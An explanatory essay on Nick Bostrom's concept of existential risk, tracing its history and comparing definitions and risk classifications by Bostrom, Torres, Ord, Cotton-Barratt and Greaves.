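# Existential risk: Nick Bostrom's definition and classification, and his argument that technology's dangers are underrated

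## Where the idea came from

An existential risk threatens humanity with extinction or with the permanent loss of most of what it could have become. Examples include a virus engineered to kill everyone and a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, even if billions of people went on living under it. The Swedish-born philosopher Nick Bostrom named the category in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argues that most existential risk over the next century or two comes from technology rather than nature, and that people underrate the danger. He also argues against halting technology, because a civilisation that permanently stopped advancing would already have lost most of its potential.

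### Writing on extinction before 2002

For most of history, people told stories about the end of the world without supposing that humanity could cease to exist. Plato wrote of cataclysms that had wiped out earlier humanities, but as part of an endless cycle, according to The MIT Press Reader's *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, Beard and Torres (2024) list what had to change before people could take human extinction seriously. Scientists largely denied that any species could die out until the zoologist Georges Cuvier showed that bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons. Until Darwin, scientists also set humans apart from the rest of nature. Religious accounts of the end, in which humanity nearly always survives in some form, had few rivals before the nineteenth century. And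 until the second half of the twentieth century, scientists agreed on no mechanism that could kill everyone, apart from the eventual running-down of the universe. Well before then, Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826) had imagined the death of all but one person, mostly by plague.

The atomic bomb gave people a specific way that humanity might destroy itself. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned in a manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, chiefly through radioactive fallout. According to The New York Review of Books, Russell also predicted in a letter to Einstein that biological warfare would eventually pose the same threat. By the early 1980s the worry had shifted from fallout to soot. Carl Sagan and four colleagues modelled how smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests across the world, an effect known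 as nuclear winter, and in 1983 Sagan told a wide audience of readers that extinction seemed a real possibility. Jonathan Schell's "The Fate of the Earth" brought the subject of nuclear catastrophe to readers of *The New Yorker*.

Bostrom cites two people close to the weapons who were also alarmed. President Kennedy is said to have put the chance of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union at between one in three and even. The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped design American nuclear strategy, reportedly thought it certain that the war would come and that everyone would die in it. Both reports are second-hand, and Kennedy was estimating the chance of war, which is far from the same as the chance of extinction. Still, they show that serious people held such fears well before anyone had a general name for them.

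Most of this literature dealt with one danger at a time. Beard and Torres consider Isaac Asimov's *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979) the first non-fiction book to survey the possible dangers. The most important survey for Bostrom was *The End of the World* (1996), by the philosopher John Leslie, which covers the science and ethics of human extinction. Bostrom calls the book excellent, refers readers to it for fuller accounts of several of his scenarios, and takes figures from it on plutonium stocks and past mass extinctions.

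Bostrom disagrees with Leslie about the "Doomsday argument". Someone who draws a ball numbered 7 from an urn has some reason to think that the urn holds ten balls rather than a million. Leslie applied that reasoning to a person's place in the order of human births. If humanity were going to last for a very long time, it would be surprising to be born so near the beginning. Bostrom thinks the argument may be sound in theory but that the human case does not meet its conditions, so his own claims about technology do not depend on it.

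Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" reached a far larger audience. Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and *Wired* printed the essay in its April 2000 issue. The Register (2000) summarised the main concern as destructive self-replication. Joy thought that genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics could all produce things that copy themselves, and he judged these technologies more dangerous than the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction. He proposed giving up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Bostrom discussed these matters with Joy while working on his own paper. Bostrom shares much of Joy's fear but rejects his remedy, at least as a general policy, and a good part of Bostrom's second argument reads as a reply to it.

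### What Bostrom's paper added

Bostrom presented an early version of the paper in April 2001 in Palo Alto, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology. His rough ranking of the ways humanity might suddenly die out put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, ahead of nuclear war, and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the finished paper in March 2002, when Bostrom was in the philosophy department at Yale.

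Few of the dangers Bostrom classified were new, but he grouped them differently. Earlier writers had mostly started from a cause, such as a bomb or a comet, and asked how much damage it would do. Bostrom started from an outcome, the permanent loss of humanity's future, and included everything that could bring it about. This made extinction one case among several. Another would be a war that destroys industry and leaves the survivors without easily mined coal or oil, so that they farm by hand for the rest of the species' existence. Someone counting deaths would rank that far below extinction. Bostrom's definition puts both in the same category, because in each case humanity loses nearly everything it might have achieved.

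Beard and Torres date the start of existential risk studies as a unified field to this paper, though they don't admire everything in it. They trace its outlook to total utilitarianism and transhumanism. Total utilitarianism holds that the right act is whichever produces the greatest sum of well-being, so additional happy lives count as a gain. Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Beard and Torres's diagnosis is fair but limited. Bostrom's original classification sorts outcomes partly by whether humanity attains "posthumanity", a society of greatly enhanced beings. Readers who don't want such a society won't see its absence as a disaster, but they can still fear extinction and accept much of what Bostrom says about which technologies might cause it.

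Bostrom also complained that scholars had neglected existential risks, writing that they had produced more work on the life-habits of the dung fly. That is true only if nuclear war is left out, since Bostrom himself describes the literature on reducing that danger as vast. The claim was more accurate for engineered pathogens, self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence, and for the question of how to compare such dangers.

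### From the Oxford institute to the 2026 paper

In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford with money from James Martin, who thought of the present century as "make or break". Sandberg (2024), in the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that its first term was to be three years and that it had three salaried researchers besides the director at first. In 2008 a conference and a book on global catastrophic risks brought together people who had been working on separate hazards. The following year Bostrom began a book on existential risk. Its chapter on artificial intelligence outgrew the rest and became the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014), after which the institute's funding rose substantially.

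The claim that people underrate these dangers got its plainest public statement in an interview that Ross Andersen conducted for *The Atlantic*. The Future of Humanity Institute's reading list gives its title, "We're Underestimating the Risk of Human Extinction", and its date, 6 March 2012. Bostrom told Andersen that the biggest existential risks "relate to certain future technological capabilities" that might arrive later this century. Machine intelligence was the first example he gave, in the passage that the weblog kottke.org reproduced under the heading *Are we underestimating the risk of human extinction?*

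Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, published in *Global Policy*, revised the classification and tied it to technological maturity instead of posthumanity. It also argued at length that even a small reduction in existential risk might be worth more than almost any other good work. In 2019 Bostrom added the "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that at some level of technology a civilisation almost certainly suffers devastation unless it achieves the right kind of global coordination. His colleague Toby Ord published *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk for general readers, in 2020.

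Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the Future of Humanity Institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg says bureaucracy suffocated it, while its farewell statement, quoted in Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, cites "administrative headwinds". Both explanations come from the institute's side of the dispute. Ough's article also credits the institute with bringing the world the concept of existential risk. This slightly overstates its role, since Bostrom had published the concept three years before the institute existed. The institute employed people to work on the subject, brought in students and produced a steady supply of papers.

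Bostrom's latest contribution is a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), on when to build superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence far more capable than any human. Marginal Revolution announced it that February in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). The paper argues that, for people alive now, even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. This looks like a reversal of the position in Bostrom's 2002 paper, but whether it is one depends on the meaning of some terms used throughout his work.

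### The terms of the arguments

Bostrom divides existential risks by origin into natural risks, such as an asteroid impact, which would exist without human activity, and anthropogenic risks, such as a laboratory-built virus, which arise from what people do. Some risks are a mix of the two. A new strain of influenza may evolve in wild birds with no human help, but Bostrom points out that travel, the food trade and city life now let a disease reach a large share of humanity much faster than before. People can also use technology to reduce some natural risks, even as it creates other dangers. For example, a rocket carrying a nuclear bomb could probably divert an asteroid if astronomers saw it early enough.

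Nobody can estimate the chance of human extinction by counting how often it has happened, so probability in this subject means credence, the degree of belief a reasonable observer would have on present evidence. Bostrom gives the example of a cave that may contain a hungry lion. A person standing outside has good reason to call the cave unsafe, even if it is in fact empty. For the same reason, Bostrom counts the first atomic explosion as an existential risk. Some of the people who built the bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but the people deciding whether to go ahead could not be sure.

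How large a risk it was is another matter. Physicists quickly dismissed the worry at the time, so the answer turns on how far anyone should have trusted their calculations. Bostrom takes up this problem in 2013, drawing on work by Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. The overall chance of a disaster has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(analysis sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(analysis flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

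Suppose an analysis puts the chance of some accident at one in a billion, but one such analysis in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and the accident has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening when there is a mistake. The chance that the analysis is wrong and the accident happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the figure the analysis gave. Most of the risk comes from the possibility that the experts made a mistake. These numbers are invented, and the formula provides no way to choose the chance of an accident when the analysis is wrong. If that chance is much smaller, the extra risk nearly disappears.

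Credences can guide decisions through expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose a town can guard against only one of two threats. A coming storm has an even chance of killing 100 people, an expected loss of 50 lives. An old dam has a one-in-a-hundred chance of bursting and drowning 20,000, an expected loss of 200. By this measure the town should repair the dam, even though the storm is far more likely to kill people. Bostrom's case for giving existential risks priority has the same structure, with a much larger number in place of the 20,000.

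That number depends on whose interests count. Bostrom distinguishes an impersonal perspective, which includes all the generations that might ever live, from a person-affecting one, which includes only the interests of people who exist now. If a store of nuclear waste will start to leak in 300 years, the leak harms nobody who counts on this person-affecting view, but on the impersonal view it matters as much as an equally harmful leak next week. Extinction is much worse on the impersonal view, because the loss of every future generation counts in addition to the deaths of the eight billion or so people now alive.

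Bostrom wrote the 2013 paper from an impersonal perspective and the 2026 paper from a person-affecting one, leaving an impersonal analysis of the same question for later. He can therefore recommend different levels of caution in the two papers without contradicting himself. He had already seen the difficulty in 2002, when he wrote that if a desirable future is one that people now alive get to share, then even a smooth eighty-year transition to an advanced posthuman society would be a major existential risk, because almost everyone now alive would die before it was complete. He called this a profound problem about value and did not try to resolve it.

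## What makes a risk existential

In 2002, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2013 he kept both parts but added a few words, defining it as a risk that threatens this life with "premature extinction" or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Most of the words in these definitions include or exclude particular cases, and "potential" has caused the most argument.

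Both versions define existential risk, the chance of an event, and leave readers to infer what an existential catastrophe is, the event itself. People often confuse the two. Convergence Analysis, a research group, quotes a biosecurity paper that gives pandemics of a certain kind a one-in-ten-thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". The intended term was presumably "existential catastrophe", since any global pandemic carries some risk of extinction. Other writers use "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably, as in the review *Extinction of the human species*. This is harmless in a review that covers only extinction, but elsewhere it obscures the half of the definition that covers other catastrophes.

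### Who has to survive, and for how long

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originates on Earth. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, asks whether that would include chimpanzees if a long volcanic winter killed every human and spared them. It would not, because a note in Bostrom's 2013 paper defines "intelligent" as able to develop language, science, technology and a culture that accumulates. Another intelligent species might evolve in the billion or so years that Earth should stay habitable, but Bostrom doesn't rely on this. Many disasters that killed all humans would also kill the great apes, and a new species could be intelligent without having the qualities that people have reason to value. If such a species did arise after ten million years, it is unclear whether the gap would count as an extinction under Bostrom's definition.

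A broad meaning of "humanity" is useful when one species changes into another. If humans evolved, or redesigned themselves, until they could no longer have children with people today, biologists would say that *Homo sapiens* had died out. Bostrom thinks this need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable, depending on what people became. He adds that permanently ruling out any such change might itself be a catastrophe. Torres discusses such changes as the problem of good extinction, and imagines a descendant species that is wiser, healthier and more altruistic than ours. If existential catastrophe meant the end of *Homo sapiens*, being replaced by these descendants would count as one.

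Torres describes an opposite case that is a problem for Bostrom's definition. Someone copies the mind of a religious extremist into a computer. The copy multiplies, and its copies make themselves vastly more intelligent, kill every human, settle the cosmos and live happily from then on. Intelligent life from Earth has survived and prospered, so under the literal wording of the 2002 definition no existential catastrophe has occurred. Bostrom can reply that this future is not "desirable", a word added to the definition in 2013. But anyone who thinks the killers' happiness outweighs the killing would still have to say that murdering everyone alive was not an existential catastrophe.

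Torres proposes to solve this by specifying whose fate matters. Under this definition, an existential catastrophe is global, reaches across generations, and kills or permanently cripples either the current population or any future population "that we care about". This gets both of Torres's cases right, but it makes what counts as a catastrophe depend on who "we" are. People who disagree about which successors they would welcome will therefore disagree about which events are catastrophes.

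Bostrom's 2013 definition includes the word "premature" because everything ends eventually. He had made this point only in passing in 2002, when he wrote that a civilisation that died after using up everything within its reach would not have suffered an existential disaster. Extinction is premature if it comes before technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest control over nature that anyone could feasibly achieve. Bostrom calls a civilisation an existential success if it achieves a good part of what it could and ends only when the universe does.

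Bostrom's definition requires the damage to be permanent. A conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, would be horrible but not existential, because humanity could recover. Torres finds this requirement too strong, since it excludes a catastrophe that crippled civilisation for a billion years if civilisation then recovered. That exclusion is odd, though the recovery would have to come just before the brightening sun made the Earth uninhabitable.

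Bostrom gives no figure for "drastic". Toby Ord's *The Precipice* drops the word and defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, Ord explains that this includes nearly complete destruction and deliberately leaves the threshold vague.

Any such threshold leaves out smaller losses that last just as long. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives an example in which governments consider forming a strong world government. This would cut this century's risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but the new government's authoritarian habits would make the whole future 5% less valuable. Accepting would keep 95% of the future's expected value, compared with 99% for refusing, so accepting is worse even though a 5% loss is too small to be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom has accepted the general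 point, writing that the concept of existential risk is most useful when the likely futures are either very good or very bad, and less useful when they vary continuously between the two.

### Whether the outcome has to be bad

Bostrom's 2002 definition more or less required an existential catastrophe to be bad. He cited a Greek myth in which Silenus tells King Midas that people would be better off not existing, and wrote that if this were true, humanity's choosing to die out would not count as an existential disaster. In 2013 he dropped this condition. Every premature extinction now counts, including any that some theory of value would regard as fairly harmless. An existential catastrophe could even be good on balance. For example, if a plague killed everyone a year before a regime of endless torture would have taken over the world, the plague would be an existential catastrophe that prevented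 a worse one.

The change lets people agree on what human extinction is while disagreeing about how bad it would be. Someone might think, for example, that it would spare animals a great deal of suffering.

Unlike the first half, the second half of the definition requires people to decide which futures are desirable. Torres objects that no fact could settle this. An anarcho-primitivist, for example, might say that life reaches its full potential when people return to hunting and gathering. Bostrom accepts that the concept depends partly on value judgements and compares it with "democracy". People of any politics can agree that a jar of pebbles is not a democracy, but other cases require such a judgement.

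That is a fair defence for extreme cases. Bostrom's example is a small population living in misery in a wrecked ecosystem, surrounded by powerful technology that nobody uses, and few people would call that a success. The defence works less well for a contented society of hunter-gatherers who never build anything more. Bostrom would call that a catastrophe because they never reach technological maturity. This test sounds factual, but the anarcho-primitivist has no reason to accept that failing it means humanity has lost anything.

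### Why risk depends on what people know

Risk in Bostrom's sense is a matter of credence, so an existential risk can exist even where there is no real danger. His example is the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945. Before the test, Robert Oppenheimer, the project's scientific leader, ordered a study of whether the bomb could start a chain of nuclear reactions that would spread through the atmosphere. Bostrom thinks the resulting report may be the first quantitative assessment of the risk of human extinction. Because this kind of risk depends on what people know at the time, it can grow or shrink as they learn more, even if nothing else in the world changes.

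Similarly, a cave that may hold a lion stops being unsafe for someone who has looked inside and found it empty. A person may still have good reason to enter an unsafe cave. Bostrom says only that a person should stay out if the expected harm of entering is greater than the expected benefit, and someone freezing to death outside might reasonably take the chance. By the same reasoning, calling the Trinity test an existential risk does not show that it was wrong to go ahead.

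If reasonable fear is enough to make a risk existential, the past contains more existential risks than one might think. Bostrom suggests that people who lived through plagues or saw comets pass may have had good grounds to think the end was near. He adds that even religious doomsdays were perhaps real risks on the evidence then available, and that prayer and the persecution of witches may have seemed like ways to reduce them. The standard of an "ideally reasonable observer" is meant to exclude mere panic, but it is hard to say what such an observer would have believed during the plague of 1348. Defining a risk as whatever will in fact happen would be worse, because nobody could know in time to use the definition in a decision.

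Bostrom applies the rule to uncertainty about values as well as facts. Suppose a completely reliable genie offers humanity any future it likes. Even if everyone agrees on what to ask for, humanity still faces an existential risk, because the future that looks best when they choose it might actually be dismal.

### Losing potential by degrees

Before *The Precipice*, Ord worked on the definition with Cotton-Barratt in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015). They start with the simplest proposal, that an existential catastrophe is an event that ends the line of our descendants. They test it on a scenario in which a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. Under the simple definition, the eruption is the catastrophe, although the regime's takeover did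 most of the damage. Bostrom's definition counts the takeover as the catastrophe.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord then change the example so that the regime leaves humanity a slight chance of escape. If the takeover is not an existential catastrophe, the term excludes the sort of event that people should try to prevent. If it is one, and humanity later escapes, an existential catastrophe has happened without any permanent loss. They conclude that "potential isn't binary", and they propose to allow for degrees by defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

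Suppose a free future is worth 100, permanent dictatorship is worth zero, and the chance of escape is 5%. The takeover cuts the expected value of the future from 100 to 5, so it is a catastrophe as soon as it happens. If escape later becomes impossible, the expected value falls from 5 to zero, which is a second catastrophe. If people do escape, it rises from 5 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a large gain of this kind an existential eucatastrophe, using Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale, and call the chance of one existential hope. The origin of life on Earth was probably an existential eucatastrophe.

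The new definition requires people to estimate probabilities about the distant future, which they do badly. Cotton-Barratt and Ord reply that definitions based on "potential" need similar assumptions but leave them unstated. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, argues that if an "unrecoverable" state is just one from which recovery is unlikely, then on pessimistic enough assumptions humanity may already be in one. This counts against defining catastrophe by how poor humanity's prospects are, but it is less of a problem for Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who define it by how much an event reduces those prospects.

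### What happened, or what people could expect

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys possible definitions, which differ partly in whether they judge an event by its actual results or by what could be expected beforehand. Suppose someone helps a stranger across the road. The delay changes who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later one of those children becomes dictator of the world forever. Judged by its results, helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this verdict strange but not obviously wrong. It would not justify spending money to stop people helping strangers, because refusing to help was just as likely to end in disaster. Judging by results also means that nobody living under a dictatorship could be certain that a catastrophe had happened, since the regime might still fall.

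Greaves prefers to judge by prospects. On her approach, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V given C] > α × (E[V] − E[V given X])

Here V is the value of the future, E[V] is its expected value on present evidence, and X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity. The fraction α has to be large, perhaps 50% or 90%. For example, if the future's expected value is 80 and extinction would reduce it to zero, then with α at 50% an event has to reduce it by more than 40 to qualify. Greaves notes that this measure works only if extinction would be enormously bad. People who deny that would need a different measure.

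Existential risk can also be defined in terms of potential, and Greaves considers three things that "potential" could mean. The first is the value of the best future that is still possible. But hardly anything becomes strictly impossible. A dictatorship with a 1% chance of collapse leaves the best possible future unchanged, and in principle a freak quantum fluctuation could bring back an extinct humanity. The second is the value to expect if humanity acts as well as it can. This leaves out cases where the trouble is that people will not act well, such as a tyranny that would fall tomorrow if every soldier refused to obey. The third is plain expected value, and Greaves concludes that it would be less confusing to say so. She calls her argument less than watertight, but a defender of "potential" would have to find a fourth meaning that works better.

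Expected value depends on which kind of probability is used to calculate it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord have objective probabilities in mind. But if the laws of physics determine everything, the actual future always has a probability of one, and no event ever changes the future's expected value. Greaves considers using the everyday sense of chance instead, in which a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads even if physics determines the result. This approach would require explaining whether the relevant chances come from biology, psychology or social science, and why. She leans towards the probabilities that the evidence supports, which are close to the credences Bostrom uses.

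Definitions based on people's expectations for the future also have a difficulty. Suppose a dictatorship has the technology to stay in power forever, but only its inner circle knows. Everyone else reasonably remains hopeful until they learn the truth. Their expectations then collapse, so the discovery looks like the catastrophe, even though it only revealed a catastrophe that had already happened.

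Greaves's solution is to ask what an event would cause, while holding the event's own causes fixed. This way of adjusting probabilities is called counterfactual imaging. A falling barometer is good evidence that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause a storm. Similarly, the discovery is evidence that people's prospects are poor, but it doesn't worsen those prospects.

Greaves considers a case in which a sadist creates a vast number of people this century and tortures them all. They outnumber everyone who could be expected to live after 2200, but they leave no descendants, and by then life has returned to normal. The loss could be as great as the loss from extinction. Greaves thinks nothing like this is a realistic concern, so she suggests excluding it by restoring the word "permanent", which Cotton-Barratt and Ord had dropped. She prefers to define an existential catastrophe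 as an event that causes the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value, where humanity means intelligent and sentient life from Earth. "Permanent" would have to refer to prospects too. Otherwise a dictatorship that happened to fall would turn out never to have been a catastrophe, which is the puzzle that Cotton-Barratt and Ord set out to solve.

### A collapse with a 90% chance of recovery

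Suppose that a nuclear war kills most people and ends industry everywhere. Suppose also that, on the best evidence, the survivors have a 90% chance of rebuilding within a few centuries, with prospects as good as before. If they fail, they farm by hand until they go extinct. If a rebuilt future is worth 100 and a failed one is worth about 0, the same as immediate extinction, the war cuts the expected value of the future from 100 to about 90.

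| Definition | If the survivors rebuild | If they never do |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | No catastrophe | Catastrophe when the last people die |
| Bostrom, 2002 and 2013 | No catastrophe | The war was the catastrophe |
| Torres | Unclear: the harm crosses generations, but it ends | The war was the catastrophe |
| Ord, *The Precipice* | No catastrophe | Catastrophe once recovery becomes a remote chance |
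| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | No catastrophe | Catastrophe when the chance of recovery disappears |
| Greaves, judging by results | No catastrophe | The war was the catastrophe |
| Greaves, preferred definition | No catastrophe | Catastrophe at a later event that destroys the chance of recovery |

The definitions disagree mainly about cases such as a war from which the world never recovers. The extinction definition is the easiest to apply, but it ignores the centuries in which people survive after humanity has lost its long-term potential. Bostrom's definition identifies the war as the existential catastrophe, which matches where most people would place the blame. However, the survivors cannot know until long afterwards whether they have been through an existential catastrophe.

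Under the expected-value definitions, a loss of 10% is too small to count as existential. These definitions are harder to apply to a gradual decline. The chance of recovery may fall by a percent or two each decade, as people forget how things worked and tools wear out, so that no single event ever destroys a large fraction of the remaining value. Convergence Analysis argues that an existential catastrophe can be slow and can go unnoticed. Treating the whole decline as one event would fit that view, but its starting date would be more or less arbitrary.

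If the survivors had only a 10% chance of rebuilding, the definitions would instead differ over the case where they succeed. The war would cut expected value from 100 to 10, so Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call it an existential catastrophe even if the survivors recovered. Under Bostrom's definition, the recovery would mean that it was not one. Ord allows for "some remote chance of recovery", but it is unclear whether 10% counts as remote.

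The choice of definition doesn't change how hard people should try to prevent the war, since the expected loss is the same, but it does change the risk estimates that people publish. Two forecasters might agree that such a war has a 10% chance of happening this century, that the survivors would have a 90% chance of rebuilding, and that any failure to rebuild would become clear only after 2100. If the war is the only danger they consider, the forecaster who uses Bostrom's definition puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at 1%, while the one who uses Cotton-Barratt and Ord's puts it at zero.

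## How existential risks differ from ordinary catastrophes

In 2002 Bostrom compared existential risks with other dangers by sorting risks in two ways. Scope is the number of people a risk affects, and intensity is how badly it affects each of them. A risk is endurable if people can recover from the harm or find ways to live with it. It is terminal if it kills them or cripples them for good. A life sentence is terminal for one person in this sense, and permanent enslavement is terminal for a people. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom gave an example of each of the other combinations:

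| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Personal | Stolen car | Death |

Probability is a third measure, which Bostrom left off the grid. A risk can therefore be existential and still be extremely unlikely.

Ageing does not fit well here. It kills everyone who lives long enough, which makes it global and terminal, yet humanity carries on because people have children. Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, suspects that this is why Bostrom later added generations to the scale. A version that Bostrom published with the astronomer Milan Ćirković in 2008 has a "transgenerational" row, though ageing still has a question mark in its box. By 2013 Bostrom had five levels of scope and three of severity:

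| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-generational | Loss of one Picasso painting | Destruction of cultural heritage | Existential risk |
| Trans-generational | Loss of one species of beetle | Dark age | Ageing |
| Global | Warming of 0.01°C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Brief global tyranny |
| Local | Congestion from one extra car | Recession in one country | Genocide |
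| Personal | Loss of one hair | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |

A trans-generational risk affects many generations, while a pan-generational risk affects all or nearly all future generations. Ageing is only trans-generational, presumably because people may one day cure it.

The new grid also separates how badly people suffer from how long the harm lasts more clearly. In 2002 Bostrom had to call a ten-year Nazi-style empire "endurable", a poor description of what its victims would suffer. In 2013 a short-lived world tyranny counts as "crushing", and only its short duration keeps it from being existential.

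Torres objects that the scale of scope still mixes space with time. For example, no row covers a survivable genetic mutation that affects one person in each generation of a family forever. Torres would measure space and time separately, so that ageing would be global in space but affect people only within their own generation. This improves the classification of risks in general but makes little difference to existential risks, which are at the extreme in both space and time.

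### Sorting the hard cases

The same event can be classified differently depending on whose fate is in question. Bostrom considers a short-lived Nazi-style empire and a conventional world war endurable for humanity, but writes that they may be terminal for the ethnic groups that an empire persecutes. He notes that genocide was terminal for several American Indian nations, but it is not existential, because the rest of humanity keeps its future.

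Bostrom wrote in 2002 that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk, because it would not permanently thwart humanity's potential, although it might destroy the cities attacked. That judgment now looks less certain, because scientists have since disagreed about how much smoke from burning cities would reach the upper atmosphere and ruin harvests. *Extinction of the human species* cites one estimate that more than 2 billion people could die in such a war, and a rival team's prediction of less soot and milder effects.

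Even the higher figure might leave about 6 billion people alive, so humanity would probably recover. But Bostrom says elsewhere in the paper that an all-out nuclear war is an existential risk as long as nobody can be sure it wouldn't exterminate humanity. By that standard, the smaller war carries some existential risk too.

He also counts moderate global warming as endurable, but lists runaway warming as a possible cause of extinction. According to *Extinction of the human species*, the United Nations climate panel thinks that doubling carbon dioxide would probably warm the world by 2.5 to 4°C. In one model, a type of low cloud could break up at 1,300 parts per million, more than four times the pre-industrial level, and add another 8°C. The modellers stress that this is very uncertain.

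### The complaint about "mere ripples"

Bostrom's examples of disasters that humanity has survived include both world wars, the Black Death, smallpox and AIDS. He wrote in 2002 that, from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", meaning that they had not greatly changed the total amount of human happiness or suffering, or settled the long-term fate of the species. *Extinction of the human species* estimates that the influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. The influenza, the world wars and the Holocaust are barely visible on a graph of world population that Bostrom published in 2013.

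Torres argues in two essays that this way of thinking makes people uncaring about any disaster that humanity would survive. In one of them, Torres quotes a later paper in which Bostrom calls a recoverable catastrophe "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Avital Balwit points out that Torres leaves out the next sentence, where Bostrom suggests that people should perhaps view both the collapse of civilisation and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes". Balwit adds that someone who calls one crime a genocide and another a murder is not excusing the murder.

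Torres replies in *A Harmful Idea* that Balwit gets almost everything wrong, and notes that she worked at the institute Bostrom ran. But the missing sentence does change the meaning of the quotation, regardless of where Balwit worked. Bostrom's reason for distinguishing existential risks from ordinary catastrophes is also independent of his wording. As the philosopher Derek Parfit argued in comparing a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone, only the second destroys the whole future.

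Balwit's reply defends only part of the 2002 passage. The Second World War produced the atomic bomb, whose first test Bostrom calls the first human-made existential risk. Humanity recovered from the war but faced different dangers afterwards because of it.

### Why the usual methods fail

People make most dangerous activities safer by learning from accidents. After a plane crash, investigators find the faulty part and airlines replace it. Nobody could do this after an existential catastrophe, so Bostrom says people have to foresee such dangers and pay to prevent them before anything has gone wrong.

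Bostrom also thinks that people lack the right instincts and customs for dealing with existential risks. Human attitudes to risk come from long experience of dangerous animals, hostile tribes, poisonous food, car accidents and the like, and fear is probably a poor guide to a kind of disaster that nobody has ever seen. The car example suggests that practice matters more than evolution. Cars are too recent for people to have evolved a response to them, but societies developed seat belts and speed limits after a great many deaths. People therefore lack good habits for existential risks largely because they haven't been able to learn by trial and error.

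Protection against existential risk is a global public good. Everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped to pay, so countries tend to provide too little. Bostrom points out that even a world government's citizens would receive only a small part of the benefit, because most of the people who would benefit have not been born. Existential risks also differ in how much cooperation they require. Any country with a space industry could build an asteroid defence for the whole planet, but an agreement to give up a dangerous line of research might fail if a single country broke it.

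There is also little evidence for estimating how likely existential risks are. Insurers can price fire cover from records of past fires, but Bostrom thinks most existential risk over the next century may lie in speculative scenarios, for which no statistical method gives precise probabilities. Betting odds don't help either, because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, as he remarked in 2002. He is right that a risk can be hard to measure without being small, but the lack of data also makes it hard to show that a risk is large.

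Bostrom's last point is that existential risks are neglected, partly because the technologies are new, partly because a researcher would have to combine many disciplines, and partly because people dislike a depressing subject. More money might not solve the problem. In 2013 he worried that it would go to relatively minor risks that established disciplines can study with familiar methods.

Other risks share several of these difficulties. Dealing with climate change, for example, also requires many countries to cooperate, and climate change also harms people who are not yet born. The difference is that nobody gets a second attempt after an existential catastrophe.

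Acting in advance has its own dangers. Bostrom concedes that few institutions could do it well. Governments might use speculative threats to justify aggression, oppressive security agencies and limits on civil liberties, which could increase existential risk. One possible safeguard he mentions is to keep total public worry roughly constant. People who worried more about existential risks would try to worry less about smaller dangers, such as a terrorist attack that kills a few thousand.

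### What smaller disasters can teach

Bostrom's claim that there is no opportunity to learn from errors is too strong. He says in a note that impacts by smaller meteors help scientists estimate the chance of a species-destroying one. In 2002 he reported that an object at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every half a million years, which is a chance of about 1 in 5,000 per century. At the time, astronomers had catalogued only a small fraction of the potentially dangerous objects. According to *Extinction of the human species*, they have now worked out the paths of 95% of asteroids wider than a kilometre, and the estimated chance of such an impact in the coming century is 1 in 120,000.

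The estimated risk from asteroids is now more than twenty times lower because people found that the ones they had mapped were not about to hit, although no asteroid has changed course. They could learn this without suffering a large impact because small impacts are the same kind of event and happen far more often.

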